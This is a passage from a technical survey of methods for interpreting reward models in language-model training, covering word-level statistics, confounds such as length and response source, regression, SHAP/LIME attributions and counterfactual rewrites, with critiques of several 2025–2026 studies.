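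The study's own data gave only weak evidence that the base model affects how a reward model ranks tokens. Reward models with the same base ranked tokens more similarly, but leaderboard position accounted for most of that similarity once the analysis included it. The two factors are hard to separate because the three highest-ranked models in the study all used the largest Gemma 2 model as their base.

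Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the idea with word dictionaries from psychology. The Big Two dictionary lists words for agency, meaning individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and for communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The second edition of the Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Using a dictionary fixes the themes before anyone sees the scores, so an analyst can't invent a theme to fit the top ten words. The same approach would work for reward bins. Using a dictionary still takes some judgment, because the Big Two dictionary contains stems such as "win", which would also match "winter" and "wing". The researchers therefore chose the full words by hand.

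The test used the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the negative questions, as expected if the words' meaning were responsible. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

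They are also relative, since even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The results for the moral dictionary were less clear. As expected, Gemma models ranked care words higher for the positive questions, and Llama models ranked them higher for the negative ones. But Llama models ranked authority words higher for both kinds of question, and Gemma models did the same with loyalty and sanctity words. A model that valued authority more shouldn't also rank authority words higher as answers to "the worst thing ever". These differences may have more to do with how familiar the words are to each model than with values.

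To find out whether the base model caused the difference in agency and communion, the researchers first asked the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and recorded the probability each assigned to 82 nouns from the Big Two dictionary. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text, so it existed before these models were trained on preferences.

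They then treated the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, reinforcement learning with a limit on how far the model may drift multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Working backwards, the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 is

$$r(x,y)=c(x)+k\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities the models give to answer $y$, $k$ is a positive constant, and $c(x)$ is another offset that depends only on the prompt. Like PMI, this is the logarithm of a ratio, and it has the same weakness for rare items. If one token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion and another's rises from 10% to 40%, the logarithms are 6.9 and 1.4, though the first token will never appear in an answer. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average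 of the two probabilities, which gives practically 0 for the first token and 0.35 for the second.

They checked this measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words for authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure ranked all ten at the top when the questions had the same format as in training. For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, it ranked "Freedom" highest. The lowest token was a pair of asterisks, which marks bold text, and the next lowest was "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

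The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves from the same two language models, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap was smaller with more data, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, leaned even further toward communion than Gemma, and the largest dataset did not close its gap with Llama.

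Because everything else was the same, the choice of base model must have caused the gap in these runs. The pretraining data may not be the reason, since the base models also differ in size, vocabulary and design. The two GRM models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but they may not be typical, because their developer used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

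An analyst who finds "freedom" near the top of a list therefore can't assume that raters preferred responses about freedom, because the word's high score may come from the base model. Comparing reward models trained from the same base model on different preference data would show how the preferences affect the scores.

### Dialect words alone and in context

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) scored single tokens and longer text for signs of bias against dialects of English. The study used ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and collections of texts written in both Standard American English and a dialect.

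For the single-token test, Elle picked tokens that occurred only in the dialect versions, such as "wanna" and "lil", and tokens that occurred only in the standard versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Each reward model scored them as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever, reworded to ask for "one word or subword". The dialect tokens scored higher on average (−4.19) than the standard ones (−4.74). Measured within each model, the average difference was 0.27 standard deviations. The difference was largest for Singaporean and Chicano English and close to zero for Indian English.

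The test with longer text used 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Each of the ten reward models scored the same correct answer after both versions. On average, scores were higher after the standard version for programming problems (by 0.43) and higher after the AAVE version for logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). For math there was no clear difference. Five models gave significantly higher scores after the standard version, three gave significantly higher scores after the AAVE version, and two showed no significant difference.

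So the single-token scores don't predict the scores in context. Elle concludes that the effect of dialect on the models' scores depends on context and not on individual words. That may be right, but these two tests can't establish it, because the first varies the response and the second varies only the prompt. A model could reward "wanna" in a response regardless of how it handles a prompt written in dialect.

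The second test also compares scores across prompts, since the two versions of a problem are different prompts. If the models learned in the usual way, from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each prompt's scores can have their own offset, so the difference of 0.43 may not show a preference for one dialect. A fair comparison would score two answers to the same prompt that differ only in dialect.

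The single-token result also has other possible explanations. "Calculate" and "regardless" are odd answers in any dialect to a question about the greatest thing ever, and they sound more formal than "wanna" and "lil". Elle didn't test the reverse question, which could have shown whether the dialect tokens score higher whatever the question is.

### Comparing direct scores with reward bins

A major strength of direct scoring is that only the word changes, so a difference between two scores comes from the words themselves. The prompt is the same each time, so its offset cancels, and the response contains no other text that could confound the comparison.

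The weakness is that people rarely answer a question with one word, and reward models are trained mostly on much longer responses. When Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers that GRM Gemma 2B scores highly, they found that "LOVE" with asterisks around it scored 9.047. That is about 4.5 points more than the word alone, while the first and twentieth tokens in that model's ranking differed by only 0.7. Grammar also seems to have little effect on the scores of such short answers. For example, GRM Gemma 2B scored "miraculous" slightly above "miracle", although the grammatical answer to the question would be a noun.

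A single question also suits only some words. "Step" can mark a clear explanation in a response, but it makes no sense as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Testing it properly would require a question that "step" could sensibly answer, and no such question may exist for words such as "however".

Unlike direct scoring, reward bins use responses of the kind the reward model is meant to judge, and every word appears in a natural context. But the bin ranking reflects the contexts in which a word occurs rather than the reward model's score for the word alone.

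Before comparing the two lists, the analyst should restrict both to words that occur in enough responses to rank and that make sense as answers to the question. If 5,000 words remain, two random lists of 50 would share half a word on average. Positive words may well rank high on both lists, though, so an overlap of ten words such as "love" and "joy" might reflect only sentiment. It helps to check whether the lists still agree among words with similar sentiment ratings and frequencies.

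A word that ranks high in both the direct scores and the bin ranking has stronger support than one that ranks high in both TF-IDF and PMI, because the direct scores come from different inputs. Such agreement suggests that the reward model responds to the word itself and that the bin ranking doesn't only reflect the text around it. Measuring how much the word adds to the score of a full response requires a word removal test.

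A word that stands out in the high bin but has an ordinary direct score is harder to interpret. It may accompany something else that the reward model scores highly, as "step" could accompany numbered instructions, or it may raise the score only when it is part of a sentence. Explanations of full responses can help to distinguish these cases. A word with a high direct score that is missing from the bin list is easier to explain. It may be too rare in the responses, like "sonder", or its effect may be too small to matter among hundreds of other words.

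The two lists can also rank the same word at opposite ends without either being wrong. Some of the models scored "impossible" highly as an answer to both "best" and "worst", presumably because it is a way of declining to choose. In ordinary responses, the word might occur mostly when a language model refuses a reasonable request, and so end up in the low bin. The reward model would then be scoring a refusal to name the best thing ever differently from a refusal to help, which a reader could only see by comparing both lists.

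## Reward that follows length, prompt or response source

When a reward model's score depends on something that also affects which words appear in a response, the word rankings can include words that had no effect on the score. For example, a scorer that only counts paragraphs ignores every word, yet its reward bins would still produce a list of words. Length, prompt and source (the model or person that wrote the response) are confounds of this kind, and almost any collection of responses varies in at least one of them.

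### A word used equally often in long and short responses

Suppose a scorer ranks responses by length alone. The 300 responses in the high bin have 400 words each, those in the medium bin have 200, and those in the low bin have 100. One word makes up 0.2% of the text in every bin and is scattered at random. A response of $L$ words contains it at least once with probability $1-0.998^L$.

| Bin | Words per response | Chance of containing the word | Presence count | PMI |
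|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 55% | 165 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 200 | 33% | 99 | −0.10 |
| Low | 100 | 18% | 54 | −0.97 |

At 0.64 bits, the word would rank above "step", which has 0.58. Its z-score is 7.0, above the threshold of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues used, so a significance test wouldn't remove it. Shuffling the bin labels wouldn't help either, because that breaks the link between score and length along with every other link.

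"Step" could be a word like this. It appears in 50%, 30% and 20% of the responses in the high, medium and low bins. If those responses had 400, 200 and 100 words, "step" would be slightly rarer per word in the responses that scored well, making up about 0.17% of the text in the high bin, 0.18% in the medium bin and 0.22% in the low bin.

The effect is largest for rare words. As a word gets rarer, its PMI with the high bin approaches 0.78 bits, while the PMI of "the" stays near zero because even short responses contain it. A scorer that rewards length would therefore move many unrelated rare words up the high bin's list, in addition to those that rank high by chance.

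Real reward models respond to length. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier findings that the longer response is the chosen one in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models exaggerate this imbalance. They trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset, and tested it on RM-Bench, which has three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and lists. The model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and only 42.4%, worse than guessing, when the wrong answer had the richer style. On math problems, accuracy was 21.4% when the wrong answer had the richer style.

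The benchmark compares versions of the same answers, so it gives better evidence than a correlation between length and score. It doesn't isolate length, though, since the richer versions also have more detail and formatting.

### Counting rates and matching lengths

The simplest correction is to count every use of a word and divide by the total number of words in the bin. In the example, the word appears 240 times in the high bin's 120,000 words, 120 times in the medium bin's 60,000 and 60 times in the low bin's 30,000. The rate is 0.2% in each bin, so a PMI computed from these rates is zero.

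Token rates are misleading for words that tend to occur once per response whatever its length, such as "sorry" at the start or "hope" in a closing line. If such a word appears once in half of the responses in every bin, it has 150 uses in each. Its presence-count PMI is correctly zero, but its rate is four times as high in the low bin as in the high bin, and its rate-based PMI with the low bin is 1.22 bits. Rates also let one response that repeats a word many times dominate the count. It is safer to compute both versions and keep only the words that both associate with the same bin.

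Length matching compares only responses of similar length. It makes no assumption about how a word's uses are spread through a text, but it needs long and short responses in every bin. The example above has no matches because length alone determines the bin.

Wang and colleagues used length matching to check whether formatting had an influence apart from length. They had calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, meant to make the model rely less on style when retrained. They then measured surface features of each response and correlated the difference in each feature between the chosen and rejected responses with the pair's weight. A negative correlation means pairs tended to get less weight when the chosen response had more of the feature than the rejected one.

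| Feature | All 74,508 pairs | 17,029 pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Words | −0.228 | not reported |
| Characters | −0.221 | not reported |
| Paragraphs | −0.131 | not reported |
| Numbered lines | −0.075 | −0.006 |
| List items of any kind | −0.073 | +0.005 |
| Headings | −0.063 | −0.018 |
| Words in capitals | −0.055 | +0.016 |

The correlations for formatting nearly vanish among pairs whose responses differ by fewer than 30 words. Wang and colleagues conclude that formatting mattered mostly because formatted responses are longer. But part of the drop may occur because responses of similar length probably also have similar numbers of list items, which leaves less variation to correlate with the training weights. Because the correlations are with those weights rather than with rewards, they describe which pairs the method gave less weight, not how the model scores a list.

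The matched sample also contains only 23% of the pairs. A set of 300 prompts with three responses each has 900 possible comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If the same share remained after matching, there would be about 200, which is too few to rank most words.

Even the word count explains only about 5% of the variance in the weights. To test whether length alone could produce the same effect, Wang and colleagues built a second set of weights from the difference in word count and retrained the model. The table gives the accuracy from single runs on RM-Bench and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

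| Weights | Correct answer has richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has richer style | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Original weights | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only weights reversed the bias instead of removing it. The correction was extremely strong, so this result doesn't show that length is a minor part of the problem. By its formula, the weight starts near 1 and falls by about 2.5 for each standard deviation of extra length in the chosen response. It turns negative at 0.4 standard deviations, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses. The baseline therefore taught the model to prefer the shorter response in many pairs where people had preferred the longer one. Wang and colleagues limited the correction to pairs within one standard deviation of the average difference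 and acknowledge that a milder version might have worked better.

### A word that marks the kind of prompt

In another invented sample, 220 of 900 responses contain "function". Nearly all of them answer coding prompts, and the reward model happens to score answers to those prompts higher than answers to anything else. If 200 of the 220 are in the high bin and 10 are in each of the others, the PMI of "function" with the high bin is

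$$\log_2\frac{200/220}{1/3}=1.45$$

which is close to the maximum of 1.58. Bradley–Terry training leaves each prompt's offset undetermined, so the reward model could produce this result without preferring answers that contain "function" to answers that don't.

Binning responses within each prompt corrects for this. If the word has no effect on how the responses to a prompt rank, the 220 responses containing it split almost evenly across the three bins, say 74, 73 and 73, and the PMI falls to 0.01.

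Within-prompt binning does not correct for length. If every prompt has one response of 400 words, one of 200 and one of 100, and the longer response always scores higher, the word in the first example keeps its PMI of 0.64. The binning can also hide a real effect. If "function" raises the scores of answers to half of the prompts and lowers them for the other half, the counts may again be close to 73 in every bin.

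Ranking within prompts ignores how far apart the scores are, so three responses to a prompt that score 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99 still go into three different bins. The analyst can instead subtract each prompt's average score from its responses' scores and sort the differences for all prompts together into three bins, which puts nearly tied responses in the medium bin. Most responses in the high and low bins then come from the prompts with the widest spread of scores, so words on those prompts' topics can rank high in both lists.

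A prompt can also affect a score by changing which of two responses is better. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found surprisingly little of this effect. They took pairs of responses from two datasets used to train a public reward model, replaced the prompt with other prompts from the same dataset, and rescored the responses. The gaps between the two responses' scores still centered on their original values, so a response that beat another on its own prompt would often beat it on an unrelated prompt too.

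Mao and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{related}}(x,y)+r_{\text{free}}(y)$$

The prompt-free part depends only on the response. For two responses, its gap is the number $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-d\big)\big]=\tfrac12$$

where the average runs over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to lead to these responses. Say the first response leads by 3 points under its own prompt, leads by 1 under a second prompt and trails by 1 under a third, all equally likely. Subtracting 1 leaves gaps of 2, 0 and −2, with win probabilities of 88%, 50% and 12%, which average 50%. The prompt-free gap is 1, and the other 2 points of the lead under its own prompt depend on that prompt.

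They tested the split on a dataset in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly in favor of longer responses, including in pairs where people had chosen the shorter one. Prioritizing pairs with small prompt-free gaps limited this growth and raised the average RewardBench score from 50.6 to 55.8.

Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free gap as prejudice, which seems too strict because insults and broken sentences make a response worse under nearly any prompt. Mao and colleagues also concede that a reward may not be the sum of two parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

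An analyst can use the prompt swap without the decomposition. After building within-prompt bins, the analyst pairs all the responses in each group with the same unrelated prompt, scores them again and makes a second word list. Words that rank high on both lists are associated with qualities that the model rewards whatever the user asked for. If the two lists are nearly identical, the analyst can learn little from the first one about how well the responses answered their prompts.

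### Who or what wrote the response

Responses from different language models differ in vocabulary as well as quality. Suppose three models wrote 300 responses each, and 200 of model A's responses are in the high bin, 70 in the medium bin and 30 in the low bin. Half of A's responses in each bin contain "certainly", and the other two models never use the word. The counts for "certainly" are then 100, 35 and 15, and its PMI with the high bin is 1 bit. Among A's responses alone, its PMI is zero, because responses with the word score no better than those without it. Within-prompt binning wouldn't reveal that the association comes from the response source if each prompt had one response from each model.

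Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, show how much the source of a response can matter. They wanted to separate what reward models learn as general rules from what they remember about particular pairs. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is

$$\mathbb{E}[p\mid\text{pair in training data}]-\mathbb{E}[p\mid\text{pair held out}]$$

where $p$ is the probability that a reward model gives to the response the user chose. To estimate it, they trained a reward model with one billion parameters on each of 25 subsets of the data, so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5. If $p$ averages 95% with the pair and 90% without it, the model could predict the choice from other pairs. If the averages are 90% and 30%, the model had to memorize it.

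Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets of preference pairs. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users, with responses by 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, with all responses by a single language model. They described each response with 84 features, added the datasets' information about users and models, and trained a small network to predict $p$ from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. They then estimated how much each group of features mattered using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its input features. The table shows the average size of the four largest contributions in PRISM.

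| Features | Pair in training data | Pair held out |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| How strongly the user preferred it | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behavior | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Model identity mattered most, even though the reward models never saw the models' names and could only have picked up their style. The reward models ranked the 21 models much as users did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.85, so their preference for some models had a basis. But they also applied it where it was wrong, and did much worse on pairs where the user preferred a response from a usually unpopular model, unless they had trained on those pairs.

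Length and complexity mattered more than twice as much for held-out pairs as for training pairs. The reward models easily predicted a user's choice when it was the longer, more complex response, but had to memorize the pairs in which the user chose the simpler one. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding features in a model's internal states, also linked very short chosen responses to memorization. The models also predicted choices well when the chosen response did what the user asked, and tended to memorize cases where the user preferred a refusal.

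Given these results, phrases typical of refusals may stand out in a word list's low bin, and phrases that the popular models use often may stand out in its high bin, whether or not the reward model responds to the phrases themselves.

All the responses in Community Alignment have the same source, but the users were a confound. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the result to recruitment because they found no difference in topics or English proficiency. However, the two groups overlap too closely for the data to separate the effect of education from that of recruitment.

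Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causal estimates. The estimates for held-out pairs are noisy because each rests on only five models. A smaller repetition with a three-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but most reward models on public leaderboards are larger.

Comparing responses only with others from the same source would remove this confound, if the analyst knows the source of each response. It would also divide the sample again, so with 21 models and 900 responses, each model would have about 43.

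### Adjusting for several features at once

Regression can adjust for several confounds without throwing away most of the sample. For response $j$ to prompt $i$, the analyst could fit

$$r_{ij}=\alpha_i+\beta_1\,\text{length}_{ij}+\beta_2\,\text{source}_{ij}+\beta_3\,\text{word}_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where "word" is 1 if the response contains the word and 0 otherwise, and "source" is 1 if a particular model wrote it. The term $\alpha_i$ gives each prompt its own baseline, so it absorbs the prompt's offset. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the average difference in reward between responses with and without the word, holding the other features fixed.

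Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, fitted a similar regression using 19 features of whole responses instead of words. They called helpfulness and harmlessness "target" features because the developers meant to reward them. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every response in Anthropic's public preference dataset of 160,800 pairs as having or lacking each feature. Revel and colleagues then compared an open reward model before and after training on this dataset.

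The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 2.09 corresponds to an 89% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.81 to 69%. So training made the model reward harmlessness, but it still rewarded eloquence substantially. Because both models scored the same text, this comparison is stronger evidence than either coefficient alone.

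Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the data in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The later model's agreement with human rankings fell from 74% to 71% of pairs. Among the features they checked, only changes in sentiment had a significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the model would newly misrank the pair rose by 13%.

A regression can adjust only for features that someone has thought to include and can measure. Revel and colleagues admit that they have no systematic way to find spoiler features, and that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. The labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness for 73% of the pairs. With a separate baseline for each prompt, these pairs contribute almost nothing to the estimates for those two features.

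Features that nearly always occur together cause another problem. Revel and colleagues removed any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variance, a standard precaution that makes the estimates more stable. The estimates for the remaining features then include the effect of the removed one. If "sorry" and refusal almost always coincide, dropping either one makes the other look responsible for the low scores.

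The regression can also miss nonlinear relationships. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticizes earlier ways of removing bias from reward models for handling only one type of bias or only simple linear correlations. Suppose responses of 200 words score best, and responses of 100 and 300 words both score one point lower. A straight line fitted to these scores is flat, so the regression makes no correction for length, and words typical of 200-word responses still look rewarded. Grouping responses into length bands would fix this case but add more coefficients to estimate.

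Adjusting for length sometimes removes part of what the analyst wanted to find. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed responses, which also have more words. If "step" introduces an explanation that adds 200 words, and the reward model rewards the explanation, a regression that holds length fixed may give "step" a coefficient near zero. That is a fair result for the word itself, but an analyst who wants to know what kind of response scores well would miss that the model rewards explanations.

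### Using a confounded list to find the confound

A confounded word list still seems useful if it leads an auditor to check for the confound. A high bin full of unrelated rare words suggests a length effect, and "function" near the top suggests checking which prompts fill the bin. An auditor who doesn't check could wrongly conclude from the same list that, for example, the model rewards technical language.

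Wang and colleagues ran such a check, though they started from a benchmark result rather than a word list. The benchmark included prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, where the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. When the full answer had the richer style, their weights reduced accuracy on these prompts by 44.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues searched the training data for phrases such as "I cannot help" and found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs and 0.56 for other pairs with a similar gap in length. Length therefore explained about 60% of the difference from the overall average, and the rest was related to refusals.

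Almost all of these pairs (92.6%) came from one safety dataset, WildGuard. When Wang and colleagues reset the pairs' weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. An auditor who saw "cannot" near the top of a low bin's list could likewise have traced the word to the refusals, their length and their source.

A word list can be worth making even when the auditor has already measured length, as another part of the same training data shows. About 30% of the pairs come from a collection in which an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model wrote the rejected ones. In all three examples that Wang and colleagues print, the rejected response contains leftover markup meant to separate chat turns, and the chosen response begins with a "Step 1" heading. Few people would think to include the markup in a regression, but it would stand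 out in a low bin's word list. If these examples are typical, "step" would rank high for this collection because of which model wrote the response.

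## Explanations from edited responses and from the model's internals

Suppose a patient asks how to take a medicine and gets one of these two responses:

- "Take these tablets with food, not alcohol."
- "Take these tablets with alcohol, not food."

The first is sensible and the second could do harm, but both contain the same seven words. Swapping one for the other in the high bin would not change any TF-IDF weight or any PMI value for single words.

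Counting pairs of adjacent words would separate these two, since "not alcohol" occurs only in the first. It wouldn't help with "I would not, in your position, combine them with alcohol", where "not" is several words before "alcohol". Quotation causes a similar problem, because a response that repeats a user's insult to object to it adds as much to the insult's count as a response that insults someone. A count of "Sydney" also can't show how many responses wrongly named it as the capital of Australia. A reward model takes the prompt and the whole response as input, so its score could depend on negation, quotation or factual errors.

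Methods that start from complete responses can, in principle, detect such differences. They take more work than counting words, and their results need as much checking as a word list does.

### Dividing a score among the words

LIME and SHAP explain the score of a single text by removing some of its words, scoring what remains and seeing how the score changes. LIME makes many shortened versions at random and fits a linear formula that predicts their scores from the words they kept, with more weight on versions close to the original. Each word's coefficient is its credit. SHAP starts from an empty text and adds the words one at a time in random order. A word's credit is the average change in score when it arrives:

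$$\phi_j=\mathbb{E}_S\big[r(S\cup\{j\})-r(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of words already present. Take an invented scorer and the response "not bad":

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "not bad" | 1 |

If "not" is added first, it changes the score by −1, and "bad" then changes it by +2. If "bad" is added first, it changes the score by −3, and "not" then changes it by +4. Averaged over the two orders, the changes are +1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad", which add up to the full score of 1. LIME gives the same credits here if it weights all four versions equally.

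However, deleting "bad" from the full response lowers the score by 2. The word helps this response but still gets negative credit, because half of its SHAP average comes from its effect in a text without "not". So SHAP credits and a word removal test can give opposite directions for a word's effect.

A response of 20 words has more than a million possible shortened versions, so the software scores only a sample. Most of these versions are broken sentences such as "tablets with not", the kind of input that Jiang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

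Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used both methods on reward models for Anthropic's public preference data. They first compared ten language models on the text alone. The best, a reward model with about 435 million parameters, ranked 72% of the pairs correctly. They then gave each model four measurements of the response: its length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. The best model's accuracy rose to 83%, and its AUC for telling chosen from rejected responses rose from 0.74 to 0.84.

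In Oprea and Bâra's results, toxicity alone added 6 percentage points of accuracy, similarity 5, length 3 and refusal 2. The four together added 11 points, less than the 16-point sum of their separate gains, as one would expect if they partly duplicated one another. Oprea and Bâra attribute much of the gain to interactions between the measurements, since each one differs little between chosen and rejected responses, but these results don't show that.

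Their main claim about interpretation is that the model's decisions depend on safety and support expressed in context, not on isolated keywords. If that is right, single-word lists would be a poor guide to this reward model. The evidence is two pairs of responses.

In the first pair, the user has said that getting drunk makes them feel better. The chosen response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead of alcohol. The rejected one is glad that the user enjoys drinking and asks how they feel without it. Some of the SHAP credits were as follows:

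| Word | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| "alcohol" | +0.72 | +0.14 |
| "mindfulness" | +0.29 | absent |
| "breaths" | +0.20 | absent |
| "emotions" | −0.15 | absent |
| "glad" | absent | +0.09 |
| "drink" | absent | −0.14 |

"Alcohol" gets five times as much credit in the response that advises against it, which Oprea and Bâra take as a sign that the model takes context into account. But a scorer that ignores context can produce the same pattern. For example, it might add up fixed points for each word and convert the total into a probability. A word worth 1 point would then raise the probability from 50% to 73% if the other words total 0, but only from 1% to 2.7% if they total −4.6, so it would get about 14 times as much credit in the first case.

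The LIME credits follow much the same pattern. "Alcohol" has a credit of 0.078 in the chosen response and 0.005 in the rejected one. The top word in the chosen response has 0.087 and the top word in the rejected one has 0.008, so the credits shrink together in the rejected response. Oprea and Bâra don't say whether the credits divide up a raw reward or a probability, or which of their models they explained.

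A word whose SHAP credit changed sign between the two responses would be better evidence, because adding up fixed points for each word can't produce that. "Alcohol" is the only word with a reported credit in both responses, and its credit is positive in both. The credits also may not belong to single words. "Using" has exactly the same credit as "mindfulness", and "deep" the same as "breaths", probably because the software treated each phrase as a unit and split its credit equally.

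The second pair concerns pranks on a schoolmate and has only LIME credits. Every listed word in both responses has negative credit, with "gullible" first in the chosen response and "poop" first in the rejected one. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model favors implicit harm over crude harm, but the credits are tiny and add up to about the same total in each response, so they don't explain the preference. The lists also look much like keyword lists.

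The claim may still be true, since a language model trained on preferences almost certainly takes context into account. Showing this would require keeping the words the same and changing the context, as in the two sentences about tablets. If the reward model consistently scored the sensible sentence higher across a few hundred such pairs, single words could not explain the result.

### Rewriting the response

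Jiang and colleagues edit responses while keeping them readable. They start with two responses to the same prompt that the reward model scores differently. They give GPT-4o both responses and their scores, and it lists the words in one of them that relate to each of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and assertiveness. It then rewrites that response once for each attribute, focusing on those words. It makes the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better.

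The reward model then scores the rewrite against the other original response. A rewrite that reverses the preference is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual. An attribute's flip rate is the share of comparisons in which its rewrite reverses the preference.

The tests used three reward models and three preference datasets, with 150 comparisons from each dataset. Jiang and colleagues checked how often at least one rewrite of each response reversed the preference:

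| Dataset | Rewrites by attribute | Best alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 69% | 26% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 | 33% | 4% |

The comparison somewhat favors the method, because GPT-4o had instructions to push each response toward a reversal and the alternatives did not. Jiang and colleagues also found that the rewrites stayed closer to the originals in meaning than the alternatives did on all three datasets, and closer in wording on all but the helpfulness data. The changes were still large. On the harmlessness data, the average edit distance was 0.65, which corresponds to changing roughly two thirds of the words. Without the instruction to stay near the listed words, it was 0.81.

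There was no check that each rewrite changed only the intended attribute. This is doubtful because the instructions told GPT-4o to make the response better or worse than the other one overall, as well as on an attribute such as assertiveness. A more helpful rewrite will usually also be longer, which brings back the confound with length. A plain paraphrase of each response would be a useful control, because in the experiments by Joselowitz and colleagues, a harmless rewording moved one model's score by more than 10 points.

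Comparing reward models on the same rewrites avoids part of this problem, since any side effects are the same for all of them. The first two of the three models shared a 0.4-billion-parameter design but were trained on different data, and the third had 1.4 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by flip rate for each model and compared the rankings. For rewrites that made the preferred response worse on the harmlessness data, the rankings of the first and third models had a Kendall's tau of 0.68. The second model's ranking had a tau of only 0.16 with the first and 0.10 with the third. The second model reacted most to changes in harmlessness, neutrality, sensitivity to private information, and whether the response avoided answering.

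Of the three models, only the second had harmlessness data in its training, so the researchers had reason to expect the difference that the method found. This is the best evidence that the flip rates are meaningful. The difference was much smaller for rewrites that improved the rejected response, where tau was between 0.54 and 0.73 for all three pairs of models.

In an example about a phone number, both versions of the smaller model preferred a response that withheld private information to one that tried to find out who owned the number, but for different reasons. The first version reversed its preference when the preferred response became ruder, more assertive, less relevant, less informative or less careful about privacy. The second reversed it only for the changes in privacy and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second version's preference has a more trustworthy basis.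 Their software picked the example because it matched each version's overall pattern, so it illustrates that pattern but adds little independent evidence for it.

The rewrites also turned up behavior that nobody had planned to test. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, the second model gave a higher score to a refusal after GPT-4o had added "the hell" to it. Jiang and colleagues then collected 110 responses in which GPT-4o had inserted this phrase, typically into a question such as "What do you mean?", and counted how often the rude version scored higher:

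| Reward model | Rude version scored higher |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 75% |
| First version, 0.4 billion | 51% |
| Second version, 0.4 billion | 56% |
| OffsetBias Llama, 8 billion | 30% |
| Skywork Llama, 8 billion | 15% |

This is close to a word insertion test, the reverse of a word removal test. With 110 pairs, 51% and 56% are consistent with no preference, while 75% is far above what chance would produce. The table gives only the direction of each change, so a model could score the rude version only slightly higher every time.

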